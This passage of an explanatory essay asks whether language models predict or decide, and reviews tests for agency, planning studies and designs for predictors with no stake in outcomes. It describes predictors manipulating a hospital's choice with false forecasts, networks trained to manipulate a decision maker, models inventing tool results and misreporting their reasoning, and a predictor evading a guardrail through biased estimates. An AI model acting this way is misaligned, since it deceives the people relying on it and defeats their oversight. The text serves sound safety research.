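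But an agent has some reason to care what other helpful assistants do, because their behavior is evidence about what helps. If most of them tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, that is probably good advice. Hubinger therefore thinks the test is mainly useful for comparing models. An investigator could reduce the problem by choosing a habit that has nothing to do with helpfulness, such as ending replies with a semicolon. Even then, an obedient agent might take the information as a hint about what the user wants. Also, neither kind of model will change its behavior unless it believes the information.

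The other test is to fill the prompt with examples of the model behaving badly. A predictor should infer that it is probably continuing the words of a bad assistant and keep behaving badly, while an agent with good aims should behave well regardless.

A predictor could pass the test as an agent if its training made a good assistant seem likely enough. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.999 that the assistant is good, and a bad assistant is ten times as likely as a good one to produce each example of bad conduct. After three examples, the probability that the assistant is bad is about 0.5. With a starting probability of 0.999999, it would be about 0.001, and the model's replies would hardly change. An agent could also fail the test. People often use examples in a prompt to show a model what they want, so a model that continues the bad conduct might be following what it takes to be an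 instruction.

Hubinger also points out that a predictor averages over the characters it might be predicting, while an agent is one of them. Suppose the treasurer's log leaves a 1% chance that she is an embezzler who would wire the cash to herself. The model should give that transfer a probability of about 0.01, so the sampler will draw it in about 100 of 10,000 runs. An honest treasurer would never do it. Such rare misconduct is a sign of a predictor, although an agent that sometimes acted at random could also produce it.

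Hubinger and colleagues suggest a further test for self-fulfilling predictions. Researchers tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and how it will turn out. If the model tends to name simple experiments, it may be choosing a future that is easy to predict. The researchers then ask again after telling the model that they will ignore its answer. If it prefers simple experiments only when its answer will be used, that is good evidence that it selects predictions for their effects. This still wouldn't show whether the model is an agent or is predicting one, so Hubinger and colleagues recommend comparing models with people. A model that behaves much more like a single-minded agent than people do is probably not just predicting a person.

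### What models lose when people train them to act

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base and RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, two families of open models now several generations old, on nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, scientific papers, news and conversations with assistants. The RLHF versions gave lower probabilities to the words that actually came next in every category, even in the assistant conversations. They were still worse after Li and colleagues trained both versions further on the same kind of text. If post-training only conditioned a predictor, one might expect the tuned model to remain good at predicting text once it had enough examples.

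They also had Llama 2 guess the last word of short narrative passages, counting how many guesses it needed.

| Llama 2 model | Exact matches | Average guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| 7 billion parameters, RLHF | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70 billion parameters, base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| 70 billion parameters, RLHF | 66.5% | 8.64 |

The number of guesses depends only on how a model ranks the words, so tuning had made the ranking itself worse, not just made the model overconfident. However, the larger model's exact matches hardly fell.

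The tuned models were much better at predicting their own text. Their most probable next word had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. The most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60% of a tuned model's replies to the same prompt, and long phrases often came in the same order, like the headings of an outline.

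Li and colleagues think the loss of predictive ability and the repetition have the same cause. To carry out a long task, an agent must be able to rely on what it will do later. For example, if each sentence has a 5% chance of wandering off the subject, a 20-sentence reply stays on the subject only 36% of the time. If the chance is 0.5% per sentence, the reply stays on the subject 90% of the time. A good predictor of human writing can't remove this uncertainty, because people wander off the subject. Li and colleagues suggest that future systems might use separate models for predicting and acting.

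These results are some evidence that post-training does more than give a predictor new information, but they don't establish that it creates an agent. A predictor would also be confident about its own text if post-training had only given it the information that it was continuing the words of one very consistent assistant. The post-trained model's difficulty with other people's writing is harder to explain this way, since further training should have given it the information that the situation had changed. But post-training may have damaged something the network needed for prediction, which wouldn't show that the network had become an agent.

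More recent work suggests that the two abilities can also support each other. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that training a model to predict how a computer will respond to an agent's commands raised its accuracy on one set of tasks from 69.9% to 78.3% and also improved its performance when it acted. This result makes a general conflict between predicting and acting less likely. It doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because predicting a computer's responses is different from predicting arbitrary documents.

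### Does a model that plans a rhyme choose it?

A model that works out the end of a sentence before writing the beginning seems to be doing more than predicting the next word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a line that ended with "rabbit".

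Lindsey and colleagues traced the calculation through "features", patterns of internal activity that they could match to a concept. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time, and the model changed the earlier words to fit. In the couplet about the carrot, changing these features had an effect only when they made the change at the line break.

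"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined. It also reports that its method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, so it presents its examples as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming that the mechanism is typical.

Accurate prediction alone can require some planning. In an online discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a commenter writing as one of its authors gives the example of the question "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" To predict whether the answer starts with "A" or "An", the model also has to predict whether the next word will be "astronomer", so training on text alone rewards looking ahead.

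Looking ahead to predict doesn't require choosing an ending. Suppose 60% of the lines that could follow the carrot end with "rabbit" and 40% with "habit", and that "like" is the next word in half of the "rabbit" lines and a tenth of the "habit" lines. The right probability for "like" is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

A predictor has to represent both endings to get this number, but it averages over them instead of choosing one. If someone suppressed its representation of "rabbit", the probability of "like" would fall to 0.1 and the line would change. So a change in the line doesn't by itself show whether the model chose an ending or averaged over several. A model that had settled on "rabbit" would give "like" a probability of 0.5, which would be a worse prediction of what people write than 0.34. Training on text therefore discourages settling on one ending, though training on the quality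 of whole poems might not.

A model that plans in order to predict well therefore doesn't meet the conditions for a decision if it only averages. If it drops "habit" because "rabbit" scores higher and writes the line to fit, it comes much closer. But it also matters what the score measures. Someone guessing how another person's poem ends ranks the possible endings by how likely they are, while the poet ranks them by how good they are. Haiku had gone through post-training, so its score could reflect either.

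Not all models plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as part of a plan only if it makes a later word more likely and suppressing it early has three effects: the next word changes, some word in between changes, and the later word no longer appears. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, ended the same couplet with "habit", but no feature met these criteria. The model seemed to pick the rhyme only at the end of the line.

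The same model did plan in some programming tasks. To sort a list of pairs by their second element, it had to write a comma and then an instruction containing the number 1. A feature for that "1" was already active before the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The base version of Gemma-2-2B also planned, but less successfully than the version tuned to follow instructions. So planning in this model came from learning to predict, and post-training improved it.

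Experiments from 2026 give a mixed picture for newer open models:

- *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.
- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changes the final rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The words leading up to the rhyme showed little sign of preparing for it, however. When the models received those words without the altered features, they usually went back to the original rhyme.
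- Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. But changing that activity affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with.
- *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested much smaller models than Haiku and found that the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any of them.

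Ma and Rui's result is a warning that a model can contain information about a later word without using it to steer its output toward that word. Larger models seem more likely to use such information, but these experiments don't cover the leading models of 2026.

### How hard does a model try?

Other researchers look at behaviour instead of internal activity. MacDermott and colleagues warn that applying their measure of goal-directedness to a language model's text alone would reveal little, since one can fit a goal to any text as easily as to Google Maps's actions. The goal has to concern something outside the text, such as whether a program the model writes passes its tests, and it can't be too easy to reach. In their experiments on a small grid with a cliff, enlarging the target lowered the score of an agent that always reached it, because hitting a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming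 for it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate how hard a model tries from how able it is. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and it manages 17 cm. It gains 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choices, so its score is 2/3. To estimate the 18 cm, Everitt and colleagues separately tested the model on each part of the task, such as measuring a single block.

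The experiments used eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a command, such as to measure block A. A program carried out the command and returned a slightly inaccurate height, and the model could improve its estimate by measuring again. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. No model reached full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close.

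These scores are out of date as a ranking of models, but they show a lasting problem with using effort to tell agents from predictors. A half-hearted agent would stop after one measurement, and so would a predictor continuing the story of a hurried worker. One of the models did better when encouraged to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. This would be expected if the prompt changed the character being predicted, but people respond to encouragement too. High effort can also mislead, because some of the weaker models got stuck in a repetitive pattern and measured the same block over and over.

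Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the program's replies instead of waiting for them. A predictor continuing a transcript would do the same, since it has no reason to stop where its own part ends, whereas invented measurements would not help an agent that wanted to build a tall tower.

There is better evidence of deciding when a model changes its action because of a result it predicts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives an example in which a mail server was rejecting messages to an unknown recipient. In its written reasoning, the trained model considered changing how the server routes mail. It predicted that this wouldn't work, because the server checks the recipient first, so it changed the recipient settings instead. If the written reasoning is accurate, this example meets all four conditions.

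A model's account of its reasoning may not be accurate. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum while separately working out its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one. To check the mail server case, an investigator could edit the predicted result in the model's reasoning and see whether the model then took the other action.

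### Whose preference is it?

A base model's computation can include planning and a simulated treasurer's weighing of her options. But training rewarded the model only for matching existing text, so there is little reason to attribute the treasurer's preference for a solvent bank to the model. If a scaffold carries out the model's predictions, the combined system acts on her preference, and the engineers who connected the two bear much of the responsibility.

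Post-trained models are harder to judge because their training selected replies for how people would receive them. A preference from this training could show up whichever character the prompt describes, and it would then make sense to call it the model's own. Everitt and colleagues found that the models they tested ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across tasks, which suggests a stable trait. But a predictor that had learned to expect the same assistant in every conversation would look just as stable, so this finding is not enough to show that the model is an agent. The written reasoning of newer models probably contains real decisions, whether one attributes them to the model or to the assistant it is predicting.

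The difference affects how engineers can fix a failure. If the bank's system starts wiring money to the treasurer because the log resembles a crime novel, the engineers can fix it by changing the log. If post-training has given the model a preference of its own, changing the log may not help, and they would then have to retrain the model.

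## Can a predictor be built so that nothing is left for it to choose?

Retraining can only remove a preference that a model already has. Several researchers have looked for designs that avoid the problem from the start. Some designs score the predictor so that it gains nothing from the effects of its answers, and others use a fixed rule to pick the answer.

### Predicting a world in which nobody reads the answer

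The oldest of these designs is the counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The oracle answers every question, but a random device sometimes erases the answer before anybody sees it. Engineers grade the oracle only on the erased answers, by comparing them with what later happens.

Suppose the earlier bank, with the reaction function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, fails with probability 0.2 if depositors read no forecast. When the device erases the answer, the probability of failure is 0.2 whatever the answer was, so the proof that honesty scores best applies again and the best report is 0.2. The oracle could still calm or frighten depositors with the answers they do read, but its score gives it no reason to.

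This works only if the oracle can't influence which answers the device erases. How people react to a missing answer also matters. If depositors expect a forecast every month, its absence might frighten them, and the oracle would then be predicting the effects of the missing forecast.

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if the person asking never learned the answer, when she knows that she will read it. Once depositors read a prediction of 0.2, the bank's probability of failure becomes 0.3. If the oracle gave 0.2 for 100 such banks, about 30 would fail.

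Sometimes, though, the reader needs to know what would happen without the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No public prediction can be correct for these patients, because if it is 70% or lower they don't get the care and their risk is 90%, and if it is higher they get the care and their risk is 20%. A counterfactual oracle would report 90%, which would give the unit good reason to provide the care, even though the patient's actual risk would then be 20%.

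A predictor that minimised its expected Brier loss would be much worse for these patients. It would announce exactly 0.7, the highest number that doesn't trigger the extra care, because its expected loss would then be 0.13, compared with 0.65 if it announced 0.9.

### Making predictors compete

The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one for each action it might take, and grade only the prediction for the action it takes. Each prediction would then have a correct answer, but the predictor could still influence which action the hospital takes.

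| Action | True probability of death | Expected loss of an honest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No extra care | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Extra care | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The predictor scores better if the patient gets no extra care, because her death without it is easier to predict than her survival with it. It can prevent the extra care by predicting that it would raise her chance of dying to 0.95. The hospital then withholds the care, so nobody finds out that the prediction was false.

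Hudson writes that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem for a single predictor if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to specify which outcomes people value.

Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors and subtract the average score of the others from each one's score. The game is then zero-sum, because one predictor can gain only what others lose. With two predictors and squared error, if they report a and b and the true probability given the chosen action is q, the first predictor's expected score is

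(b − q)² − (a − q)².

The uncertainty term q(1 − q) cancels because it is the same for both predictors, so neither one still gains from making the outcome more predictable.

The hospital also needs a rule for handling conflicting predictions. In Hudson's main theorem, it believes the most favourable prediction for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose the first predictor reports a 0.95 chance of death with extra care, while the second honestly reports 0.2. The hospital believes the second and provides the care, and the first predictor's expected score is −(0.95 − 0.2)² = −0.56. If the first predictor instead reports only a 0.1 chance of death without the care, the hospital withholds it, but the false report lowers the predictor's expected score by 0.64.

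The theorem is about equilibria, in which no predictor could improve its expected score by changing only its own reports. If there are at least two predictors and all of them know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew those probabilities herself. Every predictor also reports honestly about that action.

The proof relies on every predictor having an expected score of zero in equilibrium. If both predictors falsely made the extra care look bad, either one could switch to an accurate prediction, which would lead the hospital to provide the care and give that predictor a positive score and the other a negative one. The shared false prediction therefore couldn't be an equilibrium. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule gives this result, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are very unlikely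 to arise by accident.

An earlier version of the paper, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), describes experiments in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker had randomly generated preferences and favoured the actions that looked best to her. Hudson designed the training so that networks could improve their scores by influencing the decision maker's choice. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the actions she took but less accurate about the full range of actions, and her results soon stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and her results kept improving.

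In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision maker. When two different predictions from the same network competed, manipulation fell faster and further than when Hudson only removed the reward for it. Hudson suggests this was because the decision maker tried a wider range of actions.

Hudson hasn't tested the method on real-world data, and the theorem assumes that all the predictors have the same information. The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks which restaurant to go to but doesn't say what she would order at each. A predictor could then steer her towards a cheap dish by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal. Hudson proposes listing the actions in more detail, and he shows that a decision maker can search even a huge list with few comparisons. It is harder to see how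 this would work for the bank, where thousands of depositors react separately and nobody chooses among their reactions.

Zero-sum scoring still leaves the predictors a choice. The theorem assumes that each predictor picks the report with the best expected score, and shows that this report is honest about the action taken. A predictor that compares its possible reports in this way meets the four conditions suggested earlier for a decision.

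The incentive could also fail if the predictors are copies of each other. A predictor that follows evidential or functional decision theory might treat its rival's report as certain to match its own. It would then expect a score of zero whatever it reported, so the score would give it no reason to be honest.

### Intelligence without goals

The designers of Scientist AI want a predictor that doesn't compare its reports by their effects. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains this aim by dividing agency into three parts, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, for example, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is preferring some outcomes in the world to others, all else being equal. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Scientist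 AI would have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and very little goal-directedness.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier trained in the ordinary way, with a logarithmic score, isn't goal-directed, but one that gives double weight to one class has a preference. With double weight on rainy days, a rain program would score best by reporting a 0.67 chance of rain when the actual chance is 0.5. This is a rather weak sense of preference, because the program treats some errors as worse than others but doesn't favour rain over sunshine.

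Their account measures how much of an agent a system is, which is different from whether it makes decisions. The engineer who pressed a button whose cables had been cut had no influence on the flood, so she would count as much less of an agent, but she still made a decision. Similarly, a Scientist AI with few affordances could still make decisions about its own calculations.

Its generator, a component that proposes hypotheses and arguments, would make some of those decisions. A second component, the estimator, assigns the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject the generator's misleading arguments. But a generator could also influence the result by selecting which arguments the estimator receives, much as the earlier rain program made a high forecast more likely by choosing which calculation to run. To correct for this,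 the estimator would have to account for how the generator selects arguments.

The training data also differ from a language model's. The engineers would record that Ptolemy wrote "The Sun revolves around the Earth", rather than giving the system the sentence alone, and the system would have to infer whether the claim is true. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat the claim, while the estimator would mostly learn about the people who wrote the pages.

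### Training that ignores consequences

The most important requirement is consequence invariance. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in the training process favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have when people use them. This applies to the loss, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep, whether the effects are real, predicted or merely desired.

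The rule forbids reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also forbids the common engineering practice of releasing two versions of a program and keeping the one that does better in use. The outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments made a similar selection, which led learners to exploit their influence. Engineers may still add the results of released answers to the data for a later training run, as ordinary observations.

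Training may also include questions about consequences, even those of the predictor's own answers. Bengio and colleagues treat a released answer as an intervention, so the predictor must estimate how likely the bank would be to fail if the announcement were set to q. No learning signal passes back through q to the predictor.

Fornasiere and colleagues also propose asking, for many values of q, what would happen if the system gave the answer q. Heitzig treats their proposal as a kind of counterfactual oracle, but his objection is weaker against this version because q can be the answer that people will actually read. Asking about every q would reveal the whole reaction function. Fornasiere and colleagues admit that making these estimates accurate is an open problem.

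Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. The possible futures can be relabelled without changing the past or any of the probabilities the system started with, for example by swapping heads and tails for every coin that hasn't been tossed yet. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every predictor and its relabelled version alike. Training that rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test.

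In one example, a marker starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right each turn. The probability of a step to the right equals the announced forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the marker without ever being wrong. To steer it to +10, the predictor would announce 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right.

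A predictor that treats left and right symmetrically can't follow this steering strategy. Its forecast of a right step at −5 must equal its forecast of a left step at +5, but the strategy gives 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A strategy that pulls the marker back to 0 does pass the test, because 0 is its own mirror image, so a predictor that steers the marker toward the middle could still satisfy the definition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

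They also apply the requirement to the training process rather than to the finished predictor, because a predictor trained from a random starting point would almost certainly break the symmetry. A fair process can still produce a lopsided result, just as a fair coin has to land on one side, so they also try to show that a dangerous result is improbable.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it uses the predictor as a guardrail. The predictor estimates the probability p of a specified harm if the scaffold releases the answer and if it withholds it. The scaffold then compares the two estimates using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If p is 0.01 when the scaffold withholds the answer and 0.02 when it releases it, releasing the answer raises the log-odds by about 0.70, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

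Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The probabilities are those an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data and starting assumptions. The guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous predictor typically has to keep underestimating the harm.

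Their theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose all the randomly initialised networks are sorted into narrow bands by their loss, so that the networks in each band are about equally accurate. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction in any band. If at most one network in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 50, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 20,000.

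The proof is that the overall probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, and no band's probability can exceed the product of the two factors. The safety case therefore depends on both factors being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but don't prove.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. Suppose a mental-health chatbot could harm 100 users only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 dangerous replies to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They say the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

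However, the fraction is this tiny only if the errors are independent. A single flaw, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.001. Flaws that cause many errors at once seem likely in neural networks, which use the same internal features for many different inputs. The appendix to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* notes that the argument weakens if harmful errors follow directions in which networks can vary widely with little change in loss.

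The case for a small C_bad rests on consequence invariance. If no training signal points towards dangerous predictors, training can favour them only by accident, when danger happens to correlate with something that training does respond to. This makes a large C_bad less likely but doesn't set a limit on it. The theorem assumes that a limit exists.

Nobody can calculate either factor in practice. Researchers could search a band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

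Several other premises also rest on argument, including that the predictor will approach the ideal reasoner's probabilities with enough computation, and that it will learn to separate what is true from what people say. The engineers would also have to establish that the ideal reasoner would be safe behind the guardrail, since many releases that are acceptable one at a time could add up to serious harm. If the ideal reasoner would be safe there and training reaches that ideal, the finished system is safe whatever C_bad and R_shell are. The bound is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces along the way.

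The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse, hostile queries, or errors caused by too little data or computation. It also leaves out agents that people build around the predictor and groups of predictors that interact. It assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may not be true in an intensive care unit.

### Answering with a set of probabilities

If a bank could truthfully be told either 0.1 or 0.5, the predictor in Scientist AI only estimates what would follow from each announcement, and the scaffold picks one. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to use explicit criteria that people have audited, such as preferring the announcement with the lower predicted probability of harm.

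Heitzig wants to remove this choice too, by having the oracle report a set of probabilities. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. How hard everyone works and how much money arrives depend on what it says. If the oracle announces a single number p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

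The fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. If the oracle repeatedly announced the latest true probability, its announcements would approach 0.1 if they started below 0.8 and 0.9 if they started above it.

The founder can also react to a set. Let m be the midpoint between its lowest and highest numbers and w the distance between them. The chance of success is then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

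A wider set unsettles the founder and moves the chance of success towards a neutral baseline of 0.4, which is also the chance if the oracle gives no answer.

The oracle would still have a choice to make if its rule were to report the smallest set that contains the probability resulting from its own announcement. The set containing only 0.1 would contain the resulting probability if announced, and so would the set containing only 0.9, but neither set is inside the other. The set of all numbers from 0 to 1 would also contain it, but announcing that set would give the founder no information.

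Heitzig therefore uses a stricter test. People who receive a set of probabilities may act on any part of it, so he requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result from their doing so. The possible parts include the empty set, which counts as no answer. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, because adding probabilities to a set can add possible reactions but can't remove any.

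To find it, the oracle starts with nothing and keeps adding the results of every possible reaction:

| Step | Reactions that add a number | Set so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer leads to 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Announcing 0.40 leads to 0.31 | 0.31, 0.40 |
| 3 | Announcing 0.31 leads to 0.23; announcing both leads to 0.27 | 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40 |

Heitzig continued this process on a computer and got every number from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus a few scattered points up to 0.40.

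The smallest set can never reach 0.8 or 0.9. If every number in a set is between 0.1 and 0.4, so is its midpoint m, and g(m) is between 0.1 and 0.31. Mixing g(m) with the baseline of 0.4 gives another number between 0.1 and 0.4. The process starts at 0.4, so it stays in this range however long it runs.

Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest set that passes the test and contains the baseline and all the fixed points. It starts from 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 and grows to cover every number from 0.10 to 0.90. This range includes the optimistic possibilities but is much less informative. If the founder considered the whole range, her chance of success would be about 0.41.

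If the answer must be an interval, the smallest one for the startup runs from 0.10 to 0.40. Heitzig proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the interval runs from the probability without an answer to the fixed point that repeated announcements starting from that probability would reach. For the bank with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, the interval is 0.2 to 0.4. The lower end is the counterfactual oracle's answer and the upper end is the honest public forecast. A rain forecast doesn't affect the rain, so its interval shrinks to a single number.

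### Who chooses instead?

Heitzig claims that his oracle has nothing to choose because a rule fixes its answer in advance. The rule depends only on which sets contain which others, and it favours neither high nor low probabilities. He suggests that the scaffold in Scientist AI could use the rule to break ties, although that scaffold releases a single number and his oracle reports a set. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly suggest that a system with several consistent answers could pick the one that commits it to the least about the future.

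One can object that such rules only move the choice, since somebody still has to decide between the smallest set and the even-handed one. Heitzig calls this a real modelling decision. With the smallest set, the investors never learn that a 0.9 chance of success is possible. A designer who knew this and picked the rule for that reason would have made a decision about the startup.

The baseline also affects which answer is selected. If it were 0.79 instead of 0.4, the smallest set would extend down to 0.1 and contain nothing above 0.79. If it were 0.81, the set would contain nothing below 0.81. A slight difference in how people react to silence would therefore determine whether the founder gets a bleak or an encouraging answer, even though nobody chose the baseline for that purpose.

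The even-handed answer leaves more of the choice to the people who read it. If the founder and her investors all settle on 0.9, or all settle on 0.1, that number becomes the true probability. Many people would prefer this to letting a machine pick. But investors usually act separately, so they may end up with an outcome that none of them chose.

A scaffold that picks the announcement with the lowest predicted harm meets the four conditions for a decision, if the predictor's estimates count as part of the process. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this. They say the complete system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't, and they aim to put any agency in code that people can inspect.

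Moving the choice into a rule that people can read is better than leaving it to a hidden preference, because auditors can examine the rule before anyone uses it, recalculate its results and change it if they don't like them. But an explicit rule can still be a bad one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that when no announcement would be correct, the scaffold could release the number closest to the probability it brings about. In the intensive care unit, that number is 0.7, and the resulting probability is 0.9. The patients would get no extra care, just as they would with a predictor that maximised its score. The auditors would have to notice this and add a criterion that protects the patients.

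The reply to the objection is that a fixed rule isn't a choice by the predictor, even if the designer chose it. This seems right if the predictor's estimates are honest. Heitzig's procedure doesn't rank the possible answers by their effects, so the oracle would report the same set whether or not anyone, including the oracle, wanted the startup to succeed.

A predictor could still choose through its estimates. Suppose it had the goal of making the startup succeed and falsely estimated that silence would lead to a 0.85 chance of success. Heitzig's rule would then produce a set between 0.85 and 0.90, and an auditor who checked only the rule would find nothing wrong. The false estimate would be hard to catch because outcomes show only what followed the answer actually given. Heitzig lists how to estimate reactions to all the other possible answers as an open question.

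Engineers could test some of these estimates by withholding a few answers at random, as a counterfactual oracle does, and observing what happens when no answer is given. To test the rest, they would sometimes have to announce numbers they didn't believe, which would be hard to justify when the readers are a bank's depositors or a patient's doctors.
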